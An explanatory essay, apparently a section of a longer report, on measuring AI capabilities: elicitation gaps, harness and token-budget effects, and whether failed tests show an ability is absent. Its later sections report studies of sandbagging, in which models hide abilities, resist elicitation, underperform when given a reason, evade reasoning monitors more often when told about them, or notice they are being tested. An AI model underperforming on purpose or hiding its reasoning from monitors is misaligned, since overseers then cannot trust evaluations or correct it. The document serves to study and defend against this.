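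Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that by December AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Within two months, a new model was estimated to complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. That may well be right, but the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been far below the 24 hours forecast for December or already above it.

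*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that skilled forecasters may make this mistake over longer periods because practising on short-term questions teaches them to expect slow change. This can't be a general habit, because the participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

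Todd gives a more specific explanation. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the two trends. Such forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low if the faster trend continues and too high if it stops, so a single wrong guess can produce a long list of failures. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain, and for any one year they may be right. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for superforecasters whose forecasts were too low in the 2022 tournament and, by Todd's account, again in 2025 and 2026.

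## How much do evaluations miss when testers try too little?

Forecasters partly rely on test scores to judge what AI can already do, and a score depends on the tester as well as the model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.24 on some machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, and that its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, had scored 0.21. METR had earlier reached 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models' scores in Anthropic's report. *Frontier Lag* cites a similar 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

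The gap was even larger in a set of cybersecurity tests, where Meta's testers measured a success rate of 5% and other researchers who redid the tests with better elicitation reached 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous abilities in this area turned out to be correct, but its test couldn't support that conclusion.

Critics found both cases because they were looking for poor elicitation, so the cases show how large the gap can get but provide little evidence of its usual size. In a broader estimate, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says elicitation can improve performance by as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power.

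### Better prompts and more attempts

Prompting is the easiest method, since it changes only the text the model receives and takes someone a few hours. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes trying it on software projects that would take people months or years. At first Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Greenblatt fixed much of this with better instructions and supporting software. The guidance took an hour or two to write, and he reused much of it for other projects. But he found that different versions of the prompts and settings gave surprisingly similar results, so polishing the instructions added little.

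Testers can let a model answer several times and count only the best answer. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Each extra attempt adds to the cost, and someone has to recognise the best answer, which is easy when a program either works or crashes but hard when nobody knows the correct answer.

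In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much recognising the answer matters. They ran six models on five tests, let each model submit up to 999 answers in one run, and counted a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't.

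Even the 9 points overstate the models' performance, because the models didn't have to say which of their answers was right. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical test, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### What the "82%" measures

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) rely even more on a perfect judge in *The Capability Frontier*, where they say in the subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They gave 21 models ten tries at every question in 16 tests. They then compared the best single model's score on each test with the score from always choosing the best answer any model gave.

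| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy | Average cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best single model on each test | 82.4% | – |
| One answer from whichever model is best at that question | 88.8% | 54% |
| The best of 21 answers, one from each model | 91.7% | 66% |
| The best of 210 answers, ten from each model | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% is therefore a reduction in errors, while accuracy rises by about 13 percentage points. The size of the reduction also depends on the averaging method. The paper calculates the percentage cut in errors for each test and averages those cuts, so a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts as a 100% cut, while a rise from 40.8% to 74.2% on a hard test of command-line work counts as only 56%. If we instead use the average accuracies in the table, the share of wrong answers falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut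 of 73%.

The last two rows also assume a judge who never makes a mistake and costs nothing, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. With 210 answers to choose from, luck does some of the work. One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has science questions with four options each, and the best of 21 answers was right every time. But if 21 people guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them picked the right option would be

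1 − 0.75²¹ ≈ 99.8%.

The average cost of a question also rises from about $0.17 to $9.34, although the researchers expect a more efficient method to be cheaper. The figures show that models make different mistakes, so a user who can check answers would gain from trying several models, but not that any one model is much better than its score.

### Tools and agent software

Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, gives a model its tools and controls what it can remember. It made a big difference on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games.

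GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI investigated. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record of moves once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn, with a record of its moves but not the reasoning behind them.

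OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material when the record grew too long. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize found that it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with adapted software that kept its reasoning and summarised old material. More reasoning didn't make up for the memory lost with the standard software. Astra's best score there was far below the 96.7% it reached with the adapted software on the setting with no reasoning. Better elicitation was also cheaper in this case, with the best adapted run costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. In November, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's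 *Results*.

Good elicitation can be expensive on large projects. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an Anthropic experiment in which Claude wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, and that its own experiment with an iPhone app cost about $1,000. Attempting 200 tasks the size of the compiler once each would cost about $4 million. The paper argues that testers need large samples only to measure average performance, and that a few well-funded attempts can show the most a system can do.

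### More computing time

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but a tester has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

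Each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points. Raising it from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore gains about as much as raising it from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first, as longer runs begin to succeed, and later rises, as more of the money is spent on runs that went wrong much earlier.

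It also matters whether testers spend the tokens on one long run or several short ones. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might be 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every short run had an independent 5% chance, 25 of them would use the same 50 million tokens and would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

Short runs would then be much better. But the 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 quickly and never solves the others without a longer run. In that case, 25 short runs would solve no more tasks than one. Some tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that this second explanation is closer to the truth for the hardest problems.

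AISI has also estimated how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, here the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the set, which AISI says takes a person 12 hours.

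Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they would take a person, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller budget would predict slower progress than one who used the larger budget, even with the same models and tasks.

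Outside cybersecurity the gains vary a lot. McFadyen and colleagues compared the limits that testers usually set with much higher ones:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
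| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models. The table shows small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro because it starts from the highest token limits in common use. AISI started from 1 million tokens and reports that more computing time raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. Some published tests of the same kind stop below 1 million tokens, so they miss most of the gain.

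On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual computing limit is tiny, but a limit hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check its answers.

### Further training

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. It requires suitable examples, skilled staff and access to the model's parameters or the developer's fine-tuning service. Outside testers of a closed model often have neither kind of access. Users can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so testers who only write prompts may miss what those users will be able to do.

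Elicitation can improve after a test ends. AISI lists new agent software and new opportunities to fine-tune a model among the developments that should prompt retesting.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as restore a suppressed ability. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering worked as a safeguard, but fine-tuning might undo it. A user who fine-tunes a model on material it never saw is probably adding knowledge, though someone worried about misuse would care mainly about how much work that took.

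### How AISI's protocol avoids tuning to the test

A tester who tries enough prompts will find one that scores well by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. If the tester tries 20 prompts and reports the best result, the expected score is about 59%. On new questions, that prompt would average 50%.

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist meant partly to prevent this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members that includes the UK, draws on the protocol and adds numbers. Put together, an experiment goes like this:

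1. The testers measure a baseline, so that they can tell how much any later change adds.
2. They choose the type of analysis they will use.
3. They divide the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation.
4. They run a small pilot and fix gross failures, such as a model that misuses its tools or gives answers in the wrong format.
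5. They try out prompts, tools and settings on the tuning set. Each time they record what they changed, why, and how the score moved.
6. They settle on one configuration and run it on the evaluation set, which they have not looked at until then.
7. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

In the example with 20 prompts, the tester would still pick the lucky prompt in step 5, but its score in step 6 would be around 50%. The drawback is the small evaluation set. With 25 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the final score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

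The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes its percentages for dividing a test's questions into three sets as a rule of thumb, and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. The hardest tests have few questions to divide. A 20–30% share of McFadyen's 12 FrontierMath problems would be two to four problems. One of AISI's hacking tests, The Last Ones, can't be divided at all because it is a single task, a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. McFadyen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using the same simple software for every test, without trying to maximize performance on each one.

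### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A separate evaluation set shows whether a setup works on new questions of the same kind, but not whether the ability comes from the model or from the software around it, which was the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argued that its two settings match how people use its models. ARC Prize replied that it excludes company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web took a harder line in its headline about Astra, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

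That headline overstates the software's role. The adapted software contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, much as turning on the lights lets Harding and Sharadin's expert tell Ming vases from forgeries. GPT-5.6 Sol also used both settings and scored 38.3%, while Astra scored close to 100%. The scores come from different sets of games, but the gap is too wide for the software to be the main explanation for Astra's score. Astra already had the ability, and tests with the standard software showed only part of it.

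The standard score is still useful because ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can decide for itself which notes to keep, and believes that a future AGI should manage with those alone. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% as if they came from the same test would greatly exaggerate how much better Astra is.

On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without extra software and 97.1% with a program that researchers had designed around a small set of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the program. A general improvement in memory or tools should help at least somewhat with most games, so the uneven results suggest that the program supplied some of the know-how, though the second game may have been too hard for the model.

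Testers can check how much of a score comes from the software around a model by changing one thing at a time. If a weaker model does nearly as well in the same software, most of the score comes from the software. If the software stops helping on tasks its designers never saw, it probably contains part of the solution to the tasks they did see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* applies a simple version of the second check by accepting only setups that are general purpose and that others can reproduce.

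Human help needs the same scrutiny. *Open-World Evaluations* points out that agents get stuck on things unrelated to the ability being tested, such as CAPTCHAs. Solving a CAPTCHA for the agent removes an obstacle, but telling it which approach to try next does part of the task. Whether it is fair to tell a model that its answer is wrong depends on whether that information would be available in real use. Hackers can usually see whether they have broken into a system, so a hacking test may fairly give the model that information. But someone who asks a question from Humanity's Last Exam because they don't know the answer couldn't tell the model whether it was right.

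Whether it is fair to allow tools depends on the purpose of the test. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planners for the games. The people tested for the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. An estimate of what a person could do with Astra should include the tools, since that person would have them.

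### Is the gap shrinking?

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the elicitation gap had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. He pointed to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at many tasks with checkable answers. This training should already bring out most of what a model can do on similar tasks, at least with the amount of computing used in training. Testers might still miss a lot on messier work, where success is hard to check, but they could put a rough limit on the gap by assuming the model would do as well there as on the kinds of task it had trained for.

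Some evidence suggests that extra effort by testers raises scores only modestly. Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, with only a command line, compared with about 74% in a fuller setup. METR worked hard on agent software for its own tests, but people who share Greenblatt's view say that it gained less from this than developers gained from about six more months of training. Very large budgets also added almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, a test close to what companies train their models to do.

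The results on computing time suggest the opposite. AISI says that until late 2025 a larger computing budget rarely changed the outcome of a hacking test, because models lost track of what they were doing. Newer models can keep working for longer, so tests with a low limit now miss more of their capability than they used to. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post that draws on RE-Bench, joelbkr describes the general point as clear to experts but widely under-appreciated.

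Greenblatt has since partly changed his mind. He had expected models to manage software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's set if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. By March 2026 he thought it was about 20 times. He attributes most of this to the type of task, since a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. He thinks the models mostly face real limits on METR's tasks. But he now thinks better agent software would help more on very large projects than he used to, and Redwood Research's post predicts that such software will matter more for the next generation of models.

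These findings are consistent with each other if reinforcement learning has two effects. It gets more out of a model for a given amount of computing, which narrows the gap Greenblatt had in mind. It may also teach models to work productively for longer, which widens the gap between results on short and long tests. ARC-AGI-3 fits his argument better than it first appears to, because OpenAI had trained its models to keep their reasoning and the standard software removed it, so the test conditions no longer resembled the training.

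There is little evidence about messy work. After Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in 2025, the company thought that better prompts and business tools could have fixed many of Claude's mistakes, but it made that judgment in hindsight. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that benchmark scores overstate what models can do in messy real situations, because the tests closely resemble the training. If so, Greenblatt's upper limit on the gap is cautious, and the real gap on such work may be much smaller.

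McFadyen's study, the best direct comparison across generations, gave successive models the same software and the same budgets. Newer models solved more tasks on all five tests and succeeded more consistently on most of them. But the study varied only the computing budget, the number of submissions and the feedback. It provides little evidence about how much each generation would gain from better prompts, special tools or further training, or about a model that deliberately underperforms.

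## Can testing ever show that a capability is absent?

A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the test's conditions. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers tried too little or used the wrong method, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A failure is therefore evidence that the ability is absent, but not proof. The evidence is stronger the more likely the testers were to find the ability if the model had it.

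*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes test results as lower bounds on capability. A model that finds a security flaw in a test can do at least that much. It may do better in real use, where people can try approaches the testers never considered.

### What a failed test is worth

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability (*p*). Their test finds the ability 60% of the time when a model has it, and never reports an ability that isn't there. Call the 60% the test's sensitivity, *s*. The formula from Section 3 for missing public demonstrations applies here too, with *s* in place of *q*. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

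*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)] = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 0.146.

If the test finds the ability 90% of the time, the result is 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041. The weaker test halves the testers' estimate, and the stronger one cuts it to about a seventh.

Repeating the weaker test helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first one failed. If a second team has an independent 60% chance of finding the ability when it exists, a second failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 0.146 to 0.064. If the second team uses the same prompts and tools as the first, it will probably fail for the same reason, and the probability stays close to 0.146.

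The assumption that the test never reports a missing ability can also be wrong, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new.

*s* is the hardest number to obtain, because a failed test doesn't show how often such tests miss a capability. Its value also depends on what the testers are trying to rule out.

### What people could do with a model, and what the model might do

Testers may want to know what people could get a model to do, or what the model itself might do in situations the tests didn't cover. They use prompts, tools and fine-tuning to investigate both questions, but the answers rest on different assumptions.

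In the first case, the testers stand in for attackers. If a hundred full-time specialists can't get useful help with an attack, a lone terrorist with less time and skill probably can't either. Under Barnett and Thiergart's condition, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if attackers steal the model's parameters or the developer publishes them.

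Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably elicit more capability from a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a government, whose abilities in this area are secret. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important threats or eliciting too little of what models can do.

The comparison with attackers also goes out of date as elicitation improves, so developers have to repeat their tests. Repeating them works while the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can still restrict it. Once the parameters are public, the testers would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who ever works on the model.

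If the concern is a model acting on its own, testers need to do more than outdo human attackers, because the model might use abilities that no person managed to draw out of it. They can try prompting a version that its developer has trained to help with every request. If that version fails, the failure is evidence that the capability is absent, provided the training would have removed whatever else might have made the model underperform. The training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, since that reluctance would show up often during training. But it could miss a habit of underperforming on a few important tests, so testers need separate evidence that the model has no such habit.

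Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Failure after fine-tuning is strong evidence that the capability is absent only if a model that underperforms on the test also underperforms on the training examples, the training rewards it for doing better, and the reward is enough to change its behaviour.

Training a model to bring out its full ability on dangerous tasks can fail. Suppose testers divide ten such tasks at random into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one of the ten. There is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, where the training may not affect it. The training also can't reward better work if the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers don't know what better work looks like. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered, for which nobody could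 write training examples.

### Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by building models that hide an ability and then trying to recover it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues introduced password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the password, so they can check what the model can really do. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability.

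*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, tested password-locked models and models with a further defence against elicitation, called circuit-breaking. According to Mahran's summary in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Prompts may have done better on the questions because a multiple-choice answer takes one correct letter, while a program takes many correct steps. Testers who had checked their prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how well those prompts worked.

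Fine-tuning probably did best because it changes the model, while a prompt changes only the model's input. A new prompt leaves in place whatever makes the model give weak answers, so it works only if it happens not to trigger that behavior. Learning to stop underperforming is also a much smaller change than learning the task. Mahran suggests that a small share of the model's parameters causes the underperformance, which would explain why a few demonstrations are enough to remove it.

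In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. The first team made the three honest models difficult to rule out by giving two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, and disguising the third, a small model, as a larger one.

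The testers first had 160 person-hours in which they were not allowed to train the models, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for release was one of the two hiding abilities. Prompting misled them because prompts unrelated to the tasks, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the honest models' scores, and the testers found no principled way to tell these gains from suspicious ones.

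The testers then had 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered the full hidden ability from both sandbagging models, although the testers ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers did it afterwards. That model hid its ability only in hacking exercises, and training it on other kinds of task barely changed its hacking score. The other model underperformed on most tasks, and training it on one usually improved its performance on the rest. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can miss a narrowly hidden ability if the testers train on the wrong tasks.

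The training also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions. For the model that hid its hacking ability, the training added about 35 points while the password added only 13, so most of the gain from training did not come from unlocking hidden ability. A higher score after training shows what the model can do once trained, but is a poor measure of how much it was hiding.

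Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to resist elicitation. Its task was to find security flaws in computer code, and it reported the easy flaws while withholding the ones that a weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, would probably miss. The table gives the share of hard flaws that each model reported:

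| Model | Plain request | Ten rounds of prompting | Brief training on unrelated chat | Brief training on the weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71% | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Password-locked | 1% | 39% | 31% | 61% |
| Trained to resist elicitation | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

The weaker model found only about 8% of the hard flaws, so training on its answers can't have taught the password-locked model to find 61%. The training must have released an ability the model already had.

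In the top row, the same training reduced the unmodified model's score from 71% to 24%, although none of its capability had been hidden. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the training damaged the model.

The resistant model still reported at most 14% of the hard flaws after six times the standard amount of unrelated training, but it reported 40% after eight times. Finke and colleagues knew most of the methods they would test it against when they built it, and they say stronger methods may work. They mention a 2026 method by Ryd and colleagues that recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models. It trained the locked models on a weak model's work, then used the weak model to reward better answers.

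In its written reasoning, the resistant model also named the hard flaws about as often as the unmodified model did. The testers couldn't see that reasoning, but someone who could would have caught the model.

These experiments show that a model can retain an ability through many rounds of prompting without displaying it. They provide less evidence about models that underperform without anyone training them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models with goals of their own. But a model that reasons openly about its strategy could be easier to catch.

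### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

In October 2026, Mahran published a proof of a general limit on behavioural testing. If a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, it can give the weaker model's answer to every input. If it does, no test of its behaviour can distinguish the two.

To see why, write *P*(*x*) for what the strong model perceives when it receives an input *x*, and *W*(*x*) for what the weaker model perceives. The strong model misses nothing that the weaker one notices, so it can work out *W*(*x*) from *P*(*x*) by ignoring some detail:

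*W*(*x*) = *h*(*P*(*x*)) for some function *h*.

If the weaker model answers *E*(*W*(*x*)), the strong model can answer *E*(*h*(*P*(*x*))), which matches the weaker model's answer for every *x*. The test has zero sensitivity to such a model, so if the testers' estimate was 30% before the test, it should still be 30% after a failure.

A stronger model can imitate a weaker one, but the weaker model can't do the reverse. If it can't tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them alike, so when they need different answers it will get at least one wrong unless it is lucky. Success is therefore much better evidence that a capability is present than failure is that it is absent.

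One of Mahran's examples uses worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The strong model can read both the reasoning and the answer, while the weaker one can read only the answer. If the strong model ignores the reasoning, its replies match the weaker model's for all 20 combinations. A stricter grader who also checks the reasoning will see both models fail on the flawed solutions, but still won't know that one of them could have done better.

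The proof assumes that the model stays fixed during testing, carries no memory from one question to the next, and can compute the imitation exactly. It shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that it is likely or easy. To imitate a weaker model, the stronger one has to be able to predict how that model behaves, including its mistakes. Strictly, the theorem is about which inputs a model can tell apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient.

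The limit doesn't apply if the model cooperates, so Mahran concludes that any safety argument based only on a model failing behavioural tests has to assume cooperation. It also doesn't apply if the testers change the model by fine-tuning it or adding random noise to its parameters. Noise can disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability. Mahran cites a 2025 study by Tice and colleagues in which models were told to underperform, and noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. But Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker and less consistent effect in the auditing game's models.

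A model that imitates a weaker one can also be detected if its imitation is imperfect, though a difference between the two doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything. Evidence that the model can't influence, such as a log it has no permission to edit, is more promising. A model's written reasoning is less secure because the model writes it. In a study by Li and colleagues that Mahran describes, a monitor read the reasoning and answers of models that had successfully underperformed. It missed 2–6% of these attempts when the models had no information about the monitor, and 16–36% when they had it.

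Some evidence suggests that models underperform without being told to. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on a test but left a developer's note that gave it a reason to score badly, and it underperformed. When they removed a phrase saying its answers were being monitored, its full performance returned. This was one model in an artificial setting, and they didn't establish why it underperformed.

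Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

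### When a low probability is enough

Safety decisions don't need proof that a capability is absent, only a probability low enough for the harm at stake, so the theorem doesn't make testing useless. But that probability may be hard to reach. For example, if a single test that finds nothing is to lower the probability from 30% to 1%, it must detect the capability in about 97.6% of the models that have it. To show with 95% confidence that their test is that sensitive, testers would have to find the hidden capability in about 126 specially built models without a miss. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

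Testers can show that a capability is absent much more easily when it was already unlikely. If they estimate a 3% chance that a model has the capability, perhaps because the model is much weaker than others that have failed the same test, a failure lowers that chance to 1.2%, even if the test detects the capability in only 60% of the models that have it.

If a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability, failed tests can't fully rule that ability out. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a model has the ability, and a 5% chance that a model with the ability would hide it from every test. The tests' sensitivity then can't exceed 95%, so after a failure the probability that the model has the ability is still at least 2.1%, however thorough the testers are. If the chance of successful hiding is 50%, that probability is at least 17.6%. Beyond a certain point, testers learn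 more by finding out whether the model is cooperating than by repeating the same kind of test.

The reply therefore works best when the concern is misuse by people with fewer resources than the testers, and the developer keeps the parameters secure and repeats the tests as methods improve. It is stronger if the testers have fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations of the dangerous task and have shown that the same procedure recovers similar abilities from models in which they are known to be hidden.

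Testing that relies on human-written demonstrations works less well for abilities beyond those of the writers, or for a model that may be hiding one particular ability. A 2% chance may also be too high if the ability could help someone start a pandemic.

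## How does selective disclosure by developers distort the record?

Outsiders can rarely test the most capable AI systems, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. What developers leave out can make AI look weaker or stronger than it is.

### What developers keep back, and why

| What the developer withholds | Example | What outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The system | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal Olympiad scores in 2025 for models that nobody else could use | How the model does on other problems |
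| The result | For some time before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI knew of weaknesses in important cryptography and the public did not | That the capability exists |
| The method | The two companies have since announced the weaknesses, but not how their models found them | How much effort and human help it took |
| The test's details | A company publishes a score without the prompts, the token limit or the number of attempts | Whether the score is comparable with anyone else's |

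Developers may withhold a method because an attacker could copy it, or because it would help a rival build a better model. The law can discourage disclosure, since companies about to sell shares have to be careful about what they say in public, but it can also force them to tell investors about risks. The desire for publicity mainly affects which results companies report, because they prefer to announce records rather than failures.

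These motives can conflict within one company. In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, Axios described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A very high score on a hacking test helps a company convince investors but makes it harder to reassure governments.

### Publishing only the best score

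The leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into scores. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data that included about two million of these comparisons. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs.

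As with the tester who tried 20 prompts, picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Write σ for the standard deviation of the luck in each score. On average, the best score among *N* identical copies exceeds their true score by about

0.56σ for *N* = 2; 1.54σ for *N* = 10; 2.0σ for *N* = 27.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, so σ was about 11. A company that entered 27 identical copies could therefore expect its best score to be about 22 points too high. A model that was truly 22 points better would win only 53% of comparisons, but a gap of that size can move a model up several places on the leaderboard.

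Companies normally test versions that differ, which can raise their best score more than testing identical copies would. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are hard to use because one passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20, but both are well above what luck alone would produce at the margins of error in the Aya test. Much of the gain presumably comes from finding a version that voters prefer, so the published score is partly deserved. It still isn't comparable with the score of a company that entered one version and published whatever it got.

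LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company exploits noise when it keeps only its highest score. LMArena also denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew this. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

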